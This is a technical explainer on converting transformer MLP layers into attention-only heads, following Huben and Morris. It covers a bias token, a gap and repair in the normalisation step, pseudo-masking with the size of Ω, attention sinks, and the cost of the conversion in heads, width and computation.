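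Heads that attend only to their own position can clear the spare column during the second layer. A bilinear neuron needs only the second step, with g·x in place of a. ReGLU and GEGLU neurons work like SwiGLU neurons, except that the first step uses the approximations to ReLU and GeLU, respectively.

For a = 2 and b = 3, whose product is 6, the formula gives 5.873 with δ = 0.1 and 5.9987 with δ = 0.01. The relative error is about δ²(a² + b²)/6, so doubling the inputs means halving δ to keep the same relative error. In models that normalise each row before the MLP layer, x stays within a known range, which limits the size of the inputs.

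A wide input range, however, requires a small δ, which in turn requires high numerical precision. If a and b can reach 100 and the relative error should stay below 0.1%, δ has to be about 0.00055, and the output vectors are about 1.7 million times as long as w. For a = b = 1, the two SiLU terms in S(δ(a+b)) are then 0.00054802 and −0.00054742, and the answer depends on the small difference in their sizes. 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough for this, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three significant digits, so the terms would usually cancel and give a product of zero.

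Extreme values seem to occur in practice. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) reports the kurtosis, a measure of how far rare values exceed typical ones, of several layer inputs in a SwiGLU model with 300 million parameters. Kurtosis was about 36 for the inputs to the attention projections and about 1,900 for the SwiGLU products. A training method that reduced the first figure to about 3 left the second almost unchanged. A δ small enough for the rare large products would therefore reduce precision on the many small ones, and someone converting a real SwiGLU model would probably have to choose δ separately for each neuron.

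## How is a whole transformer converted, and does the proof hold?

Theorem 3 replaces a single MLP layer. When a whole model is converted, its original attention heads must work on a table with an extra row and column. The bias token must also reach every layer in usable form, because each converted layer depends on it.

Theorem 6 of Huben and Morris covers all of this. It says that attention heads can substitute for the MLP layers of any transformer whose activation function is a generalised SiLU. The paper defines a transformer as a chain of tables X₀, X₁, …, X_m, where each table follows from the previous one by one of two rules:

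```
attention layer:  X_{j+1} = LayerNorm(X_j + h₁(X_j) + h₂(X_j) + …)
MLP layer:        X_{j+1} = LayerNorm(X_j + f(X_j))
```

The two kinds of layer don't have to alternate, so a chain of attention layers alone also counts as a transformer.

The proof is by induction over layers. The claim to prove is that the converted model's table after j layers is X_j ⊕ [1], the original model's table at that layer plus the bias token. For j = 0, this only requires adding the bias token and the new column to the input.

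Suppose the table is X_j ⊕ [1]. If the next layer is an MLP, the heads from Theorem 3 turn it into (X_j + f(X_j)) ⊕ [1]. If the next layer is an attention layer, its heads need slightly larger matrices. In both cases, LayerNorm then has to act on the enlarged table as it did on the original.

After the last layer, the model drops the extra row and column and makes its predictions from X_m as before. The total number of layers stays the same, so a model with 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers becomes one with 24 attention layers. Only the masks depend on N, so one set of weights works for texts of any length.

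### Padding the original heads

An original head h should still add h(X) to the ordinary rows, and it should add nothing to the bias token's row or the new column. Huben and Morris pad its matrices and its mask like this:

```
new QK = QK ⊕ [1]      new OV = OV ⊕ [0]      new mask = mask ⊕ [1]
```

The zeros in the new mask keep the ordinary positions and the bias token from attending to each other. Ordinary positions have the same scores and the same allowed positions as before, so their weights don't change. The bias token attends only to itself, and the new OV matrix reads zero from it. The output is h(X) ⊕ [0], as required. (The proof calls the original heads "induction heads". This is a slip, since Elhage and colleagues coined that term for one particular kind of head.)

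Without those zeros, the bias token would draw attention away from the text. In the two-position example from the beginning, position 2 gave weights of 0.75 to position 1 and 0.25 to itself, from exponentials of 3 and 1. A bias token with a score of 0 would add another exponential of 1. The weights would become 0.6 for position 1, 0.2 for position 2 and 0.2 for the bias token, and the head would move (0, 1.2) to position 2 instead of (0, 1.5).

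The 1 in the new QK matrix doesn't affect the head's output, because the bias token can attend to only one position and gives it a weight of 1 whatever the score. But it raises the rank of QK by one, so a head with internal dimension 128 would need a dimension of 129. Using 0 instead avoids this.

Neuron-emulating heads have to see the bias token and original heads must not, so the converted model needs two kinds of mask. The heads may also differ in how they handle position. Elhage and colleagues' toy models don't store positions in the residual stream. They add a position vector to each row just before computing queries and keys. *further comments*, a set of notes for the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes a similar design and points out that the values and the MLP layers get no position information. If p is the position vector, a neuron-emulating head in such a model would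 add

```
σ((x + p)·v) (x·v) w
```

when the neuron adds σ(x·v) (x·v) w. The new heads therefore have to leave out the position vectors, while the original heads keep theirs.

### Why the conversion needs a residual connection

The heads add zeros to the bias token's row, so only the residual connection preserves the bias token from one layer to the next. If each layer's output replaced the table instead of being added to it, the first layer would turn X₀ ⊕ [1] into X₁ ⊕ [0]. Huben and Morris note that all the scores in the next converted layer would then be 0. Each position would divide its attention equally between itself and an empty row, and each neuron would shrink to the linear function (x·v) w / 2. They contrast this dependence on the residual connection with a 2021 result that attention networks without residual connections or MLPs converge rapidly to a table of rank 1.

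If each head's mask can be chosen freely, though, heads can also replace the residual connection. By Theorem 7, heads that attend only to their own position can apply any linear map, including the one that copies every row unchanged. Elhage and colleagues mention such an "identity attention head" as a way to simplify their equations. The conversion therefore needs some way to copy the table forward, but it doesn't have to be a residual connection.

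### Does the normalisation step hold?

In the MLP case, the induction step ends with the claim

```
LayerNorm((X_j + f(X_j)) ⊕ [1])  =  LayerNorm(X_j + f(X_j)) ⊕ [1]
```

and the attention case ends with a claim of the same form. LayerNorm works on one row at a time. It subtracts the row's mean from every entry and divides by the row's standard deviation. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, write it as

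```
LayerNorm(x) = (x − μ) / √(|x|²/D − μ² + ε)
```

where μ is the mean of the row and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Most models then multiply each column by a learned number, its gain, and many also add a learned vector to every row.

The claim would be true if LayerNorm left the new row and column alone. But an ordinary LayerNorm on the enlarged table computes the mean and the standard deviation over all D+1 entries, and a small calculation is enough to refute the claim. Take D = 2, ignore ε, and set all the gains to 1:

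| Row of the enlarged table | What LayerNorm returns | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0), an ordinary row | (−0.27, 1.34, −1.07) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1), the bias token | (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) | (0, 0, 1) |

Anyone converting a model can easily correct for LayerNorm's change to the bias token by adjusting the weights. At D = 12,288, the width of GPT-3, LayerNorm would turn the token's 1 into √D, or about 111, and each of its zeros into about −0.009. Without the adjustment, a head built for a 1 would have far too steep a sigmoid and would behave almost like a ReLU neuron. The adjustment is possible because the bias token attends only to itself, so its row never depends on the text and can be computed in advance for every layer.

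The error in the ordinary rows is more serious because it varies from row to row. In a wide model, a row with mean μ and standard deviation s has roughly −μ/s in the new column, where the proof needs a 0, and making the model wider doesn't reduce this error. The neuron-emulating heads use the new column to distinguish the bias token from the other tokens, so they would compute wrong scores for the ordinary positions.

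So the proof of Theorem 6 has a gap at this step. Defining the normalisation to skip the new row and column would close the gap, but the converted model would then contain a non-standard layer. There appears to be no published correction, and the NeurIPS workshop page for Huben and Morris doesn't mention one.

### Repairing the step

The gap is easiest to close for RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that LLaMA and several other large models use. It divides each row by its root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean:

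```
RMSNorm(x) = x / √(|x|²/D + ε)
```

Leave out ε for a moment. An ordinary row (x, 0) is exactly as long as x, but the average now runs over D+1 entries, so the result is too large by a factor of √((D+1)/D). The bias token's 1 becomes √(D+1). Both factors are the same for every text, so the gains can absorb them:

```
old columns:  multiply the gain by √(D/(D+1))
new column:   set the gain to 1/√(D+1)
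```

With these gains, RMSNorm turns the enlarged table into RMSNorm(X) ⊕ [1]. For the row (1, 3, 0), RMSNorm without gains gives (0.55, 1.64, 0). Multiplying by √(2/3) gives (0.45, 1.34, 0), whose first two entries match RMSNorm of (1, 3). When ε is included, replacing ε by εD/(D+1) and multiplying the new column's gain by √(1+εD) makes the equality exact.

This covers more than the definition in Theorem 6, where normalisation comes after each addition. The original transformer uses that arrangement, called post-norm. Jiang and colleagues explain that most later models, including the GPT series, are pre-norm, which means each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the unnormalised stream.

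```
X_{j+1} = X_j + layer(Norm(X_j))
```

The induction works for pre-norm models too, as long as each layer reads Norm(X_j) ⊕ [1]. With RMSNorm, the same gains achieve this.

LayerNorm needs an extra step because it also subtracts each row's mean. Jiang and colleagues show how to remove these means in advance in a pre-norm model. Adding the same number to every entry of a row doesn't change LayerNorm's output, and every layer reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean from each row of the starting table and from every vector that a head or neuron writes therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged. All rows of the residual stream then have mean zero, and for such rows LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same function. Jiang and colleagues use this to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which takes less compute, and the repair for RMSNorm then applies.

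It is also possible to keep LayerNorm in the converted model. The bias token then needs a mean of zero as well, which (0, …, 0, 1) doesn't have. Two extra columns solve this, with the entries 1 and −1 for the bias token and zeros for all other positions. The gains become

```
old columns:      multiply the gain by √(D/(D+2))
two new columns:  set the gain to √(2/(D+2))
```

In the example, subtracting the mean turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and the enlarged row is (−1, 1, 0, 0). LayerNorm gives (−1.41, 1.41, 0, 0), and the gain of √(2/4) returns it to (−1, 1, 0, 0), which matches the original model. The bias token (0, 0, 1, −1) also comes out unchanged. The neuron-emulating heads can then ignore the column with the −1 and work as before.

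Many LayerNorms also add a learned vector c to every row, including the bias token's. To avoid this, *further comments* moves c into the next layer's weights. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b, it can add b + cW instead of b, and the normalisation no longer has to add anything. Interpretability researchers routinely do this to simplify a model. In a conversion, the drawback is that an MLP layer without bias terms may gain some.

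Post-norm LayerNorm, the case Theorem 6 states, needs more than moving c into the next layer's weights, because the residual connection also carries c forward. By my calculation, two extra heads per layer are enough, each with internal dimension 1 and attending only to its own position. Before each normalisation, they subtract the mean from every ordinary row and remove from the bias token whatever the previous LayerNorm added to it. The other heads write only vectors with mean zero, and each gets an extra entry in its OV matrix so that it reads nothing from the bias token. The conclusion of Theorem 6 therefore holds for LayerNorm in either position, but with different matrices from those in the proof.

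### Bias terms in the MLP layers

MLP neurons usually compute α(x·v + b), with a learned bias b for each neuron, and the layer adds a constant vector at the end. Huben and Morris assume "without loss of generality" that these terms are already folded into the model's weight matrices by the "bias trick", which relies on a column that holds a 1 in every row. Elhage and colleagues describe the same trick, but while setting layer normalisation aside.

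With normalisation, the column doesn't stay constant. Take the rows (1, −1, 1) and (5, −1, 1), where the last entry is meant to be constant. Their root mean squares are 1 and 3, so RMSNorm leaves the first constant at 1 and shrinks the second to 1/3. A neuron with b = 6 would receive a bias of 6 at one position and 2 at the other, and no fixed gain can correct both. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) treats this as a general weakness of pre-norm models, in which parts of the residual stream that ought to be independent interfere through their shared normalisation factor. The bias token's column doesn't have this problem because ordinary rows hold a 0 there, and rescaling leaves 0 unchanged.

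Bias terms in the attention heads can do the job instead. Many models have them, although the paper's definition of a head leaves them out. For a plain SiLU neuron with input bias b, the four lists of the neuron-emulating head become

```
query   =  (v, 0),   plus a bias of b
key     =  (0, …, 0, −1)
value   =  (v, −b),  plus a bias of b
output  =  (w, 0)
```

An ordinary position now has a score of 0 with itself and −(x·v + b) with the bias token, so σ(x·v + b) of its attention goes to itself. It reads a value of x·v + b from itself and −b + b = 0 from the bias token. The head therefore adds SiLU(x·v + b) w, exactly as the neuron does.

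The entry −b in the value list is needed to cancel the value bias at the bias token. A value bias adds the same constant to a head's output whatever the attention pattern is, because the attention weights sum to 1 (see *further comments*). Take the neuron from the earlier numerical example, with v = (1, 0.5) and w = (2, −1), and give it a bias of 1. For the row (1, −4), the weighted sum is −1 and the bias raises it to 0, so the neuron adds nothing. The head divides its attention equally between the two positions. With the −b, the value at both positions is 0, so the head also adds nothing. Without it, the value at the bias token would be 1, and the head would add half of w, which is (1, −0.5).

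The constant vector at the end of the MLP layer is simpler to handle. The attention layer's output bias can add it to every row, and one more head, in which each token attends only to itself, can subtract it from the bias token's row. The original heads need a similar correction if they have value biases, since each would otherwise add a constant to the bias token's row.

Pre-norm models with LayerNorm can also keep the bias trick if one column of the residual stream is held at 0 in every row and each LayerNorm gives that column a gain of 0 and an additive term of 1. Every layer then receives exactly 1 in that column. This includes the bias token's row, so the neuron-emulating heads still need the −b.

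### What equal expressivity means

The expressivity of an architecture is the set of functions that its models can compute, over all choices of weights. An attention-only transformer computes nothing that a standard one can't, because a standard transformer can set V2 to zero in all its MLP layers, and those layers then add nothing. (In a post-norm model, each of these empty layers still brings a LayerNorm. It does no harm: apart from the effect of ε, normalising a row twice is the same as normalising it once, and the gains can wait for the second time.)

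With the repairs, Theorem 6 gives the reverse inclusion, that every standard transformer with generalised SiLU activations has an attention-only counterpart that computes the same function. The two architectures are therefore equally expressive for these activations.

The equality holds only if both architectures allow any number of heads, any masks, extra tokens and any width. It doesn't automatically hold between models of a given size. An attention layer that replaces a 2048-neuron MLP layer has 2048 heads, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the 8 heads of an ordinary layer could compute the same thing.

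Without the extra token or normalisation, a causal attention-only model can apply only a linear map to the first row, so it can't match even a single SiLU neuron there.

For models with ReLU or GeLU neurons, the theorem gives only an attention-only transformer that approximates the original. This applies to GPT-3, the GeLU model Huben and Morris use to illustrate the size of a converted model.

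## Can an ordinary causal transformer do this without a special mask?

The neuron-emulating heads need a stricter mask than the causal mask ordinary language models apply. Huben and Morris's Theorem 9 moves this stricter mask into the head's QK matrix. The result is approximate, and it works under a causal mask only if the bias token comes first in the sequence, rather than last as in the paper.

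### Writing the mask into the scores

Let M be the mask we want, for example "attend to yourself and the bias token only". Give each row a one-hot position code, which is N extra columns with a 1 in column i for position i and zeros elsewhere. Then enlarge the head's matrices:

```
new QK = | QK   0  |      new OV = | OV  0 |
         | 0   Ω M |               | 0   0 |
```

The codes of positions i and j select the entry of M in row i and column j, so the table of scores becomes X QK Xᵀ + Ω M. This adds a large constant Ω to the score of each allowed pair and leaves the other scores unchanged. Huben and Morris call this pseudo-masking. *Positional Attention* (2024) has a similar lemma for patterns in which each position attends to exactly one position. It uses scores of T for allowed pairs and −T for forbidden ones.

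How large does Ω have to be? Suppose the original scores lie between −b and b. Every row has at least one allowed position, whose new score is at least Ω − b, while a forbidden position scores at most b. So

```
weight on one forbidden position  ≤  exp(b) / exp(Ω − b)  =  exp(2b − Ω)
```

With N positions, the total weight that leaks to forbidden ones is less than N exp(2b − Ω). This is below a tolerance e if

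```
Ω > ln(N/e) + 2b
```

The allowed positions all gained the same Ω, so their weights relative to each other don't change. The head's output at any position is therefore off by at most 2e times the length of the longest row of X OV. Making the tolerance 1000 times smaller adds only about 7 to Ω. But Ω also depends on b, so the theorem guarantees a small error only for tables X whose entries stay within some fixed range.

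The bound on Ω can be much lower for a neuron-emulating head. Its score between any two ordinary positions is 0, and only its score on the bias token depends on the text. With pseudo-masking, a position's own score is exactly Ω, so each forbidden position gets a weight of at most exp(−Ω), however large x·v is. The 2b term therefore drops out, and the condition becomes Ω > ln(N/e). For 1024 positions and a tolerance of one in a million, Ω = 21 is enough.

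### Why the bias token has to come first

Pseudo-masking can only restrict the architecture's mask further. If that mask forbids a pair of positions, that pair's attention weight is 0 for any Ω, so Theorem 9 requires the architecture's mask to allow every pair that M allows. The mask from Theorem 3 fails this condition when the architecture's mask is causal, because its bias token is in the last position and every other position has to attend to it.

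Huben and Morris's misprinted causal mask (i ≤ j) would let every token attend to a bias token in last place, which may be why the problem went unnoticed. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard causal mask, which lets only the last token attend to the last position.

Moving the bias token to the front solves this:

```
bias token last:  | I  1 |      bias token first:  | 1  0 |
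                  | 0  1 |                         | 1  I |
```

The mask on the right has no ones above the diagonal, so a causal mask permits every connection in it. The first position is the only one that works for the bias token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention never updates the first token from other tokens, while every later token can attend to it. The bias token's row therefore stays independent of the text without pseudo-masking.

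The earlier example, with v = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and the rows (1, 2) and (1, −4), shows the effect. The neuron adds about (−0.54, 0.27) at the second text position. With the bias token in front and a plain causal mask, that position has scores of 1 on the bias token, 0 on the first text position and 0 on itself, which give weights of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The head then adds (0.42, −0.21), which has the wrong signs. With Ω = 10, the scores are 11, 0 and 10, the weight on the first text position falls to about 0.00001, and the output is correct to within 0.0001.

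The original heads also need a pseudo-mask, because the causal mask now lets them attend to a bias token they must ignore. The pseudo-mask has to block only that position, but these heads' scores do vary with the text, so their Ω has to grow with b.

Huben and Morris claim that their theorems together convert a standard transformer into an attention-only one with the standard mask. This is correct to within a small error if we put the bias token first and make the repairs to the normalisation step.

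### How large is Ω for GPT-2?

Huben and Morris calculate Ω ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ for the largest GPT-2 model, which has D = 1600, a context of 1024 tokens, and heads with internal dimension 64. They use a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁴⁶, which they take to be the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The correct figure is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, but this barely changes Ω because the tolerance appears inside a logarithm.

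Nearly all of it comes from the term 2b. A score xᵢ QK xⱼᵀ is at most B² times the norm of QK, where B is the length of the longest row. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a row. Huben and Morris take B = 10⁴ from measurements of the residual stream. For the norm, they assume that all weights lie between −1 and 1, conclude that each of QK's two thin factors has a norm of at most √64 = 8, and get 8 × 8 = 64 for QK. They then use 8 in the formula instead of 64. The usual scaling of scores, which divides them by √64, would turn 64 into 8, but they don't mention that step in the example.

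The bound of 8 is also wrong. The thin factors are 1600-by-64 matrices, and one whose entries are all 1 has a norm of √(1600 × 64) = 320. The worst case for QK, including the scaling, is therefore 320 × 320 / 8 = 12,800.

However, B = 10⁴ is far too pessimistic. GPT-2 normalises each row before the attention heads use it, and a normalised row of 1600 entries has a length of about √1600 = 40, ignoring the learned gains.

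| Assumptions | Sufficient Ω |
|---|---|
| The paper's figures (B = 10⁴, norm 8) | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Norm 64, as the paper derives | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Norm 12,800, the true worst case for such weights | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| Norm 12,800, with normalised rows (B = 40) | 4.1 × 10⁷ |
| Neuron-emulating heads only, no bound on scores needed | 108 |

The guarantees in the first four rows cover weights that no trained model is likely to have. Huben's demonstration code used Ω = 1000 on random matrices, a value much closer to what the neuron-emulating heads need than to what the worst case requires.

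### What large constants do to the arithmetic

A very large Ω is harmful because rounding can remove the neuron's nonlinearity. The paper's Ω is about 1.6 × 10⁹, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart. A neuron-emulating head compares the scores Ω and Ω − x·v, and if x·v is smaller than 64 in size, both round to the same number. The head would then compute the linear function (x·v) w / 2, as it does when the bias token is lost for lack of a residual connection.

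At Ω = 1000, the spacing between adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers is about 0.00006, which is harmless for most purposes. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the spacing would be 4, which would badly distort most neurons.

With one-hot codes, the head can avoid rounding errors in the allowed scores by subtracting Ω from the forbidden pairs instead of adding it to the allowed ones. This replaces ΩM with −Ω(1 − M) in the QK matrix and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The allowed scores are then exactly 0 and −x·v, and rounding affects only scores whose weights are practically zero. GPT-2 implements its causal mask similarly, by setting forbidden scores to −10¹⁰.

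Subtracting also helps with normalisation. If the position code is part of the residual stream, each normalisation rescales it by a factor that depends on the rest of the row. With ΩM, a position's own score and its score on the bias token would then increase by different amounts, making the sigmoid wrong. With −Ω(1 − M), the allowed pairs gain zero whatever the factor is. The code still increases each row's norm, which slightly changes how much normalisation shrinks the original columns. It is cleaner to leave the code out of the residual stream and add it just before computing queries and keys, as Elhage and colleagues do with position vectors in their toy models.

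### Shorter position codes

One-hot codes add a column for every position. The block ΩM also has a rank of about N, so the head that implements a pseudo-masked neuron no longer has internal dimension 1.

Two columns are enough in principle. Place the positions on a circle and give position i the code (cos(2πi/N), sin(2πi/N)). The product of the codes for positions i and j is then

```
cos(2π(i − j)/N)
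```

This equals 1 when i = j and is smaller otherwise, so multiplying it by Ω favours each position's own row. (The bias token needs the same Ω added to its score, for which a query bias is enough.) The trouble is that neighbours are close together on the circle. For them the cosine is about 1 − 2π²/N², so a position's own score exceeds its neighbour's by only about 20Ω/N². For a neuron-emulating head, the condition Ω > ln(N/e) turns into roughly

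```
Ω > (N²/20) ln(N/e)
```

For 1024 positions and a tolerance of one in a million, Ω is about 1.1 million, compared with 21 for one-hot codes. At that size, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.125 apart, so x·v would be accurate only to about a tenth. Subtracting doesn't help here, because the score for a position's own row contains Ω(cos² + sin²), which has a rounding error of about the same size. 64-bit arithmetic avoids the problem.

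*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, lists several codes for attending to one chosen position. One-hot codes have width proportional to N. A code of nearly orthogonal vectors has width proportional to log N, and the dot product of two different vectors stays close to 0. This looks like the best compromise here, since Ω doesn't need the factor N². Another code has constant width and stores the numbers j and j². Its score can be 2ij − j², which is largest at j = i, where it is exactly 1 higher than at the neighbouring positions. But the separate terms reach N², so this code has the same precision problem as the circle.

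With any of these codes, some of the head's weights depend on the context length, unlike with exact masks. Even with one-hot codes, Ω has to grow with ln N. This is typical of such constructions. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) concludes that softmax attention can imitate attention to only the highest-scoring positions if, for example, the scores are scaled up or the position codes are unbounded.

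Many language models already use a kind of circular position code. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position, with a different speed for each pair. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, which separates neighbours well because cos(1) is only 0.54. But after 44 tokens it has made almost exactly seven full turns and the cosine is back to 0.9998, so a head has to combine several speeds to tell such positions apart.

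*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a rotary head can put more than 1 − ε of its attention on its own position, for any ε and any fixed maximum length. Without position encoding this is impossible, because when a text repeats a single token, all its rows are the same, and so are their scores. The paper also reports heads in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attend almost entirely to their own position and rely mostly on the fastest rotations.

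The score on the bias token should be −x·v at every distance, but rotary encoding multiplies it by a cosine that changes with distance. Gemma's slowest pair turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so after 8,000 tokens the score would have shrunk by about a third. The same paper tested a variant that leaves the slowest pairs unrotated, which would remove this problem. In 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, the variant with a quarter of the pairs unrotated had a slightly lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than full rotary encoding (4.441 against 4.463).

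### Training with pseudo-masks

Huben and Morris warn that pseudo-masking would interact badly with dropout and with ℓ² penalties on the entries of QK. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. If it zeroes the 1 in a position's code, that position loses its pseudo-mask for the whole step.

An ℓ² penalty pushes every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so it acts most strongly on Ω. Little opposes this push, because the leaked attention weights are around exp(−Ω) and changing Ω slightly has almost no effect on the model's predictions. Ω would probably shrink until the leak became large enough to affect the predictions. This isn't a problem if the model is converted after training and not trained further.

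### Do real models already have a bias token?

Many language models direct a lot of attention to the first token even when it isn't relevant, a pattern called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured the attention from the last token of 4096-token texts to the first, averaged over 256 texts. Except in the two lowest layers, the first token often received more than half of the total. Removing the initial tokens badly damaged the model's performance because it also removed a large part of the softmax denominator.

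Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 77% of the heads in the largest GPT-2 and 99% in LLaMA3-8B have one. In LLaMA3-8B, they found that the first token's values (what a head copies from it) are much smaller than those of other tokens. So the first token, like the bias token, has a position that all others can attend to, a key that attracts attention, and little content to copy.

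An experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closer still. They trained models with 60 million non-embedding parameters in which every head had an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero, which is effectively a bias token. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% now had one on the extra key. Validation loss barely changed, at 3.72 compared with 3.73. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. These heads seem to need somewhere to put attention while adding little or nothing to their output.

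Attention heads appear to need a sink because softmax makes their weights sum to 1. When Gu and colleagues removed this constraint by replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each score, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2% in models with a billion parameters, while the loss was slightly worse (3.10 instead of 3.07). The neuron construction needs a bias token for the same reason.

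Other researchers interpret sinks differently. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep models from mixing too much information between tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes work in which sinks add nearly the same vector at every position, like a constant bias. According to a recent analysis from work on models that combine images and text, mentioned in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink carries structured global information.

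These differences matter for the comparison. If a head copies a vector u from its sink instead of zero, a neuron-emulating head built on that sink would add

```
SiLU(x·v) w + σ(−x·v) u
```

The second term is an unwanted sigmoid neuron. Another head could cancel it if u is the same for every text, but not if u carries information about the text.

The evidence for sinks is therefore good, but the idea that trained heads use them to compute neurons is only an analogy. A head that emulates a neuron has to attend only to the current position and the sink, and divide its attention between them according to x·v. Gemma has heads that always attend to the current position, but without a shift towards the sink, such a head just applies a linear map. *Round and Round We Go!* compares these heads to a residual connection and suggests that they may be a training "bug". Another Gemma head attends to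 the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. Its attention depends on content, and the first token serves as the "off" state, but the head copies from a neighbouring position, which no MLP neuron does.

### Learned offsets in the softmax

Some models no longer need a token for this purpose. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models in which each head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets it give no attention to any token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Miller's "off-by-one" softmax of 2023, which adds a constant to the denominator. In gpt-oss the added term is exp(s), where s is the head's learned bias. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the same mechanism as including an extra score in the softmax and then discarding its share.

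Suppose such a head could attend only to its own position, with a score of a. Its weight would be

```
exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(s))  =  σ(a − s)
```

The offset turns a head that would otherwise be linear into a sigmoid gate that multiplies x OV by σ(a − s), even at the first position of a text. If the head also has a key bias, it can make a equal to x·v. Setting s = 0 and using the OV matrix from Theorem 3 then gives exactly a SiLU neuron. This construction would need a mask or pseudo-mask that makes each position attend only to itself, but no bias token or extra column.

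The gpt-oss models don't have such a mask. Their layers alternate between full causal attention and a window of 128 tokens, and a neuron would need a window of one. They also keep their MLP layers, which use SwiGLU. The offset doesn't seem to have made the first token redundant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that a head cannot use the offset to add a constant, because the offset has no value vector. The paper hypothesises that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token to add one.

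## What does the conversion cost in heads, dimensions and computation?

The conversion needs one attention head for each MLP neuron, and transformers have far more neurons than heads. In GPT-2 Small, each attention layer has 12 heads and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. The converted model keeps the 12 heads in each attention layer and replaces each MLP layer with a layer of 3,072 heads.

| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-3 |
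|---|---|---|
| Width D | 768 | 12,288 |
| Heads in an original attention layer | 12 | 96 |
| Heads that replace an MLP layer | 3,072 | 49,152 |
| Ratio of these head counts | 256 | 512 |
| Ratio of MLP to attention parameters | 2 | 2 |

GPT-3 has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers, so the conversion raises its total from 9,216 heads to about 4.7 million. Handling normalisation and bias terms adds only a few heads per layer.

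The two ratios differ because ordinary heads are large. A GPT-3 head has internal dimension 128, so its four thin factors hold 4 × 128 × D = 512D numbers. A neuron's input and output vectors hold 2D numbers, so one head is as big as 256 neurons. The MLP layer has twice as many parameters as the attention layer, which makes 2 × 256 = 512 neurons per head. In general, a model with 4D neurons per MLP layer and D/d heads of internal dimension d per attention layer has 4d neurons per head. This ratio depends only on d, so it doesn't change if the model gets wider but its heads stay the same size.

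Only 0.2% of the heads in a converted GPT-3 would move information between positions, as Huben pointed out, but those heads hold a third of the parameters.

SwiGLU models need more heads. The two-layer approximation described earlier uses five heads per neuron, one for the gate and four for the product. At GPT-3's width, a SwiGLU layer with the usual 8D/3 neurons has 32,768 neurons, so it needs 163,840 heads. It also needs 32,768 spare columns if all the gates are computed at once.

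### Width

The residual stream grows by very little if the architecture allows exact masks. It grows much more with pseudo-masks that use one-hot position codes. For GPT-3's width and two context lengths, the numbers of columns are:

| Version | Columns | N = 2,048 | N = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact masks | D + 1 | 12,289 | 12,289 |
| Pseudo-masks | D + N + 1 | 14,337 | 143,361 |
| First version, with three layers per MLP | 5D + N + 1 | 63,489 | 192,513 |

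At GPT-3's context length of 2,048, pseudo-masks make the residual stream 17% wider. At a context length of 131,072, they make it almost 12 times as wide, and 91% of its columns hold position codes. Shorter position codes would avoid most of this growth, and codes added only to the queries and keys would avoid all of it.

### Parameters

At internal dimension 1, the conversion doesn't change the number of learned parameters. Standard software would use about twice the memory because it would store each head's four lists separately, but the extra lists are copies or constants.

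However, if every head must have the model's usual internal dimension, such as d = 128, each neuron-emulating head takes up 512D numbers instead of 2D, and the converted layer is 256 times as large as the MLP layer. For GPT-3, one converted layer would hold about 309 billion numbers, almost all of them zeros, compared with 174 billion in all of the model's original attention and MLP layers together.

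### Computation

An MLP layer multiplies N rows by a D-by-4D matrix and then by a 4D-by-D matrix, which takes 8D²N multiplications. With SiLU, it also takes one exponential per neuron and position, or 4DN in total.

Now suppose standard attention code runs the same layer as heads of internal dimension 1, computing all the scores first and applying the mask afterwards. Each head fills an N-by-N table of scores, with one multiplication per entry, and then multiplies each weight by a value. That is 2N² multiplications per head, for 4D heads:

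```
                      multiplications    exponentials
MLP layer             8D²N               4DN
heads, all scores     8D²N + 8DN²        4DN²
```

(The 8D²N in the last row assumes that the code computes x·v once and uses it for both the query and the value. Code that computes all four lists separately needs 16D²N.)

The conversion adds N/D times as many multiplications as the MLP uses, where N is the number of positions and D is the model's width. For GPT-3 this ratio is 2,048/12,288, or one sixth, which is small for a layer with 49,152 heads. For GPT-2 Small, with 1,024 positions and a width of 768, it is four thirds. At GPT-3's width and 131,072 positions, it is nearly 11.

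The number of exponentials increases by a factor of N. In one GPT-3 layer, it goes from about 100 million to 206 billion. There are as many attention weights, and storing them all at once in a 16-bit format would take about 412 gigabytes. Exponentials and memory traffic would therefore probably slow the layer down more than the multiplications do. Skipping the future positions that a causal mask forbids halves both the number of exponentials and the memory needed for the weights.

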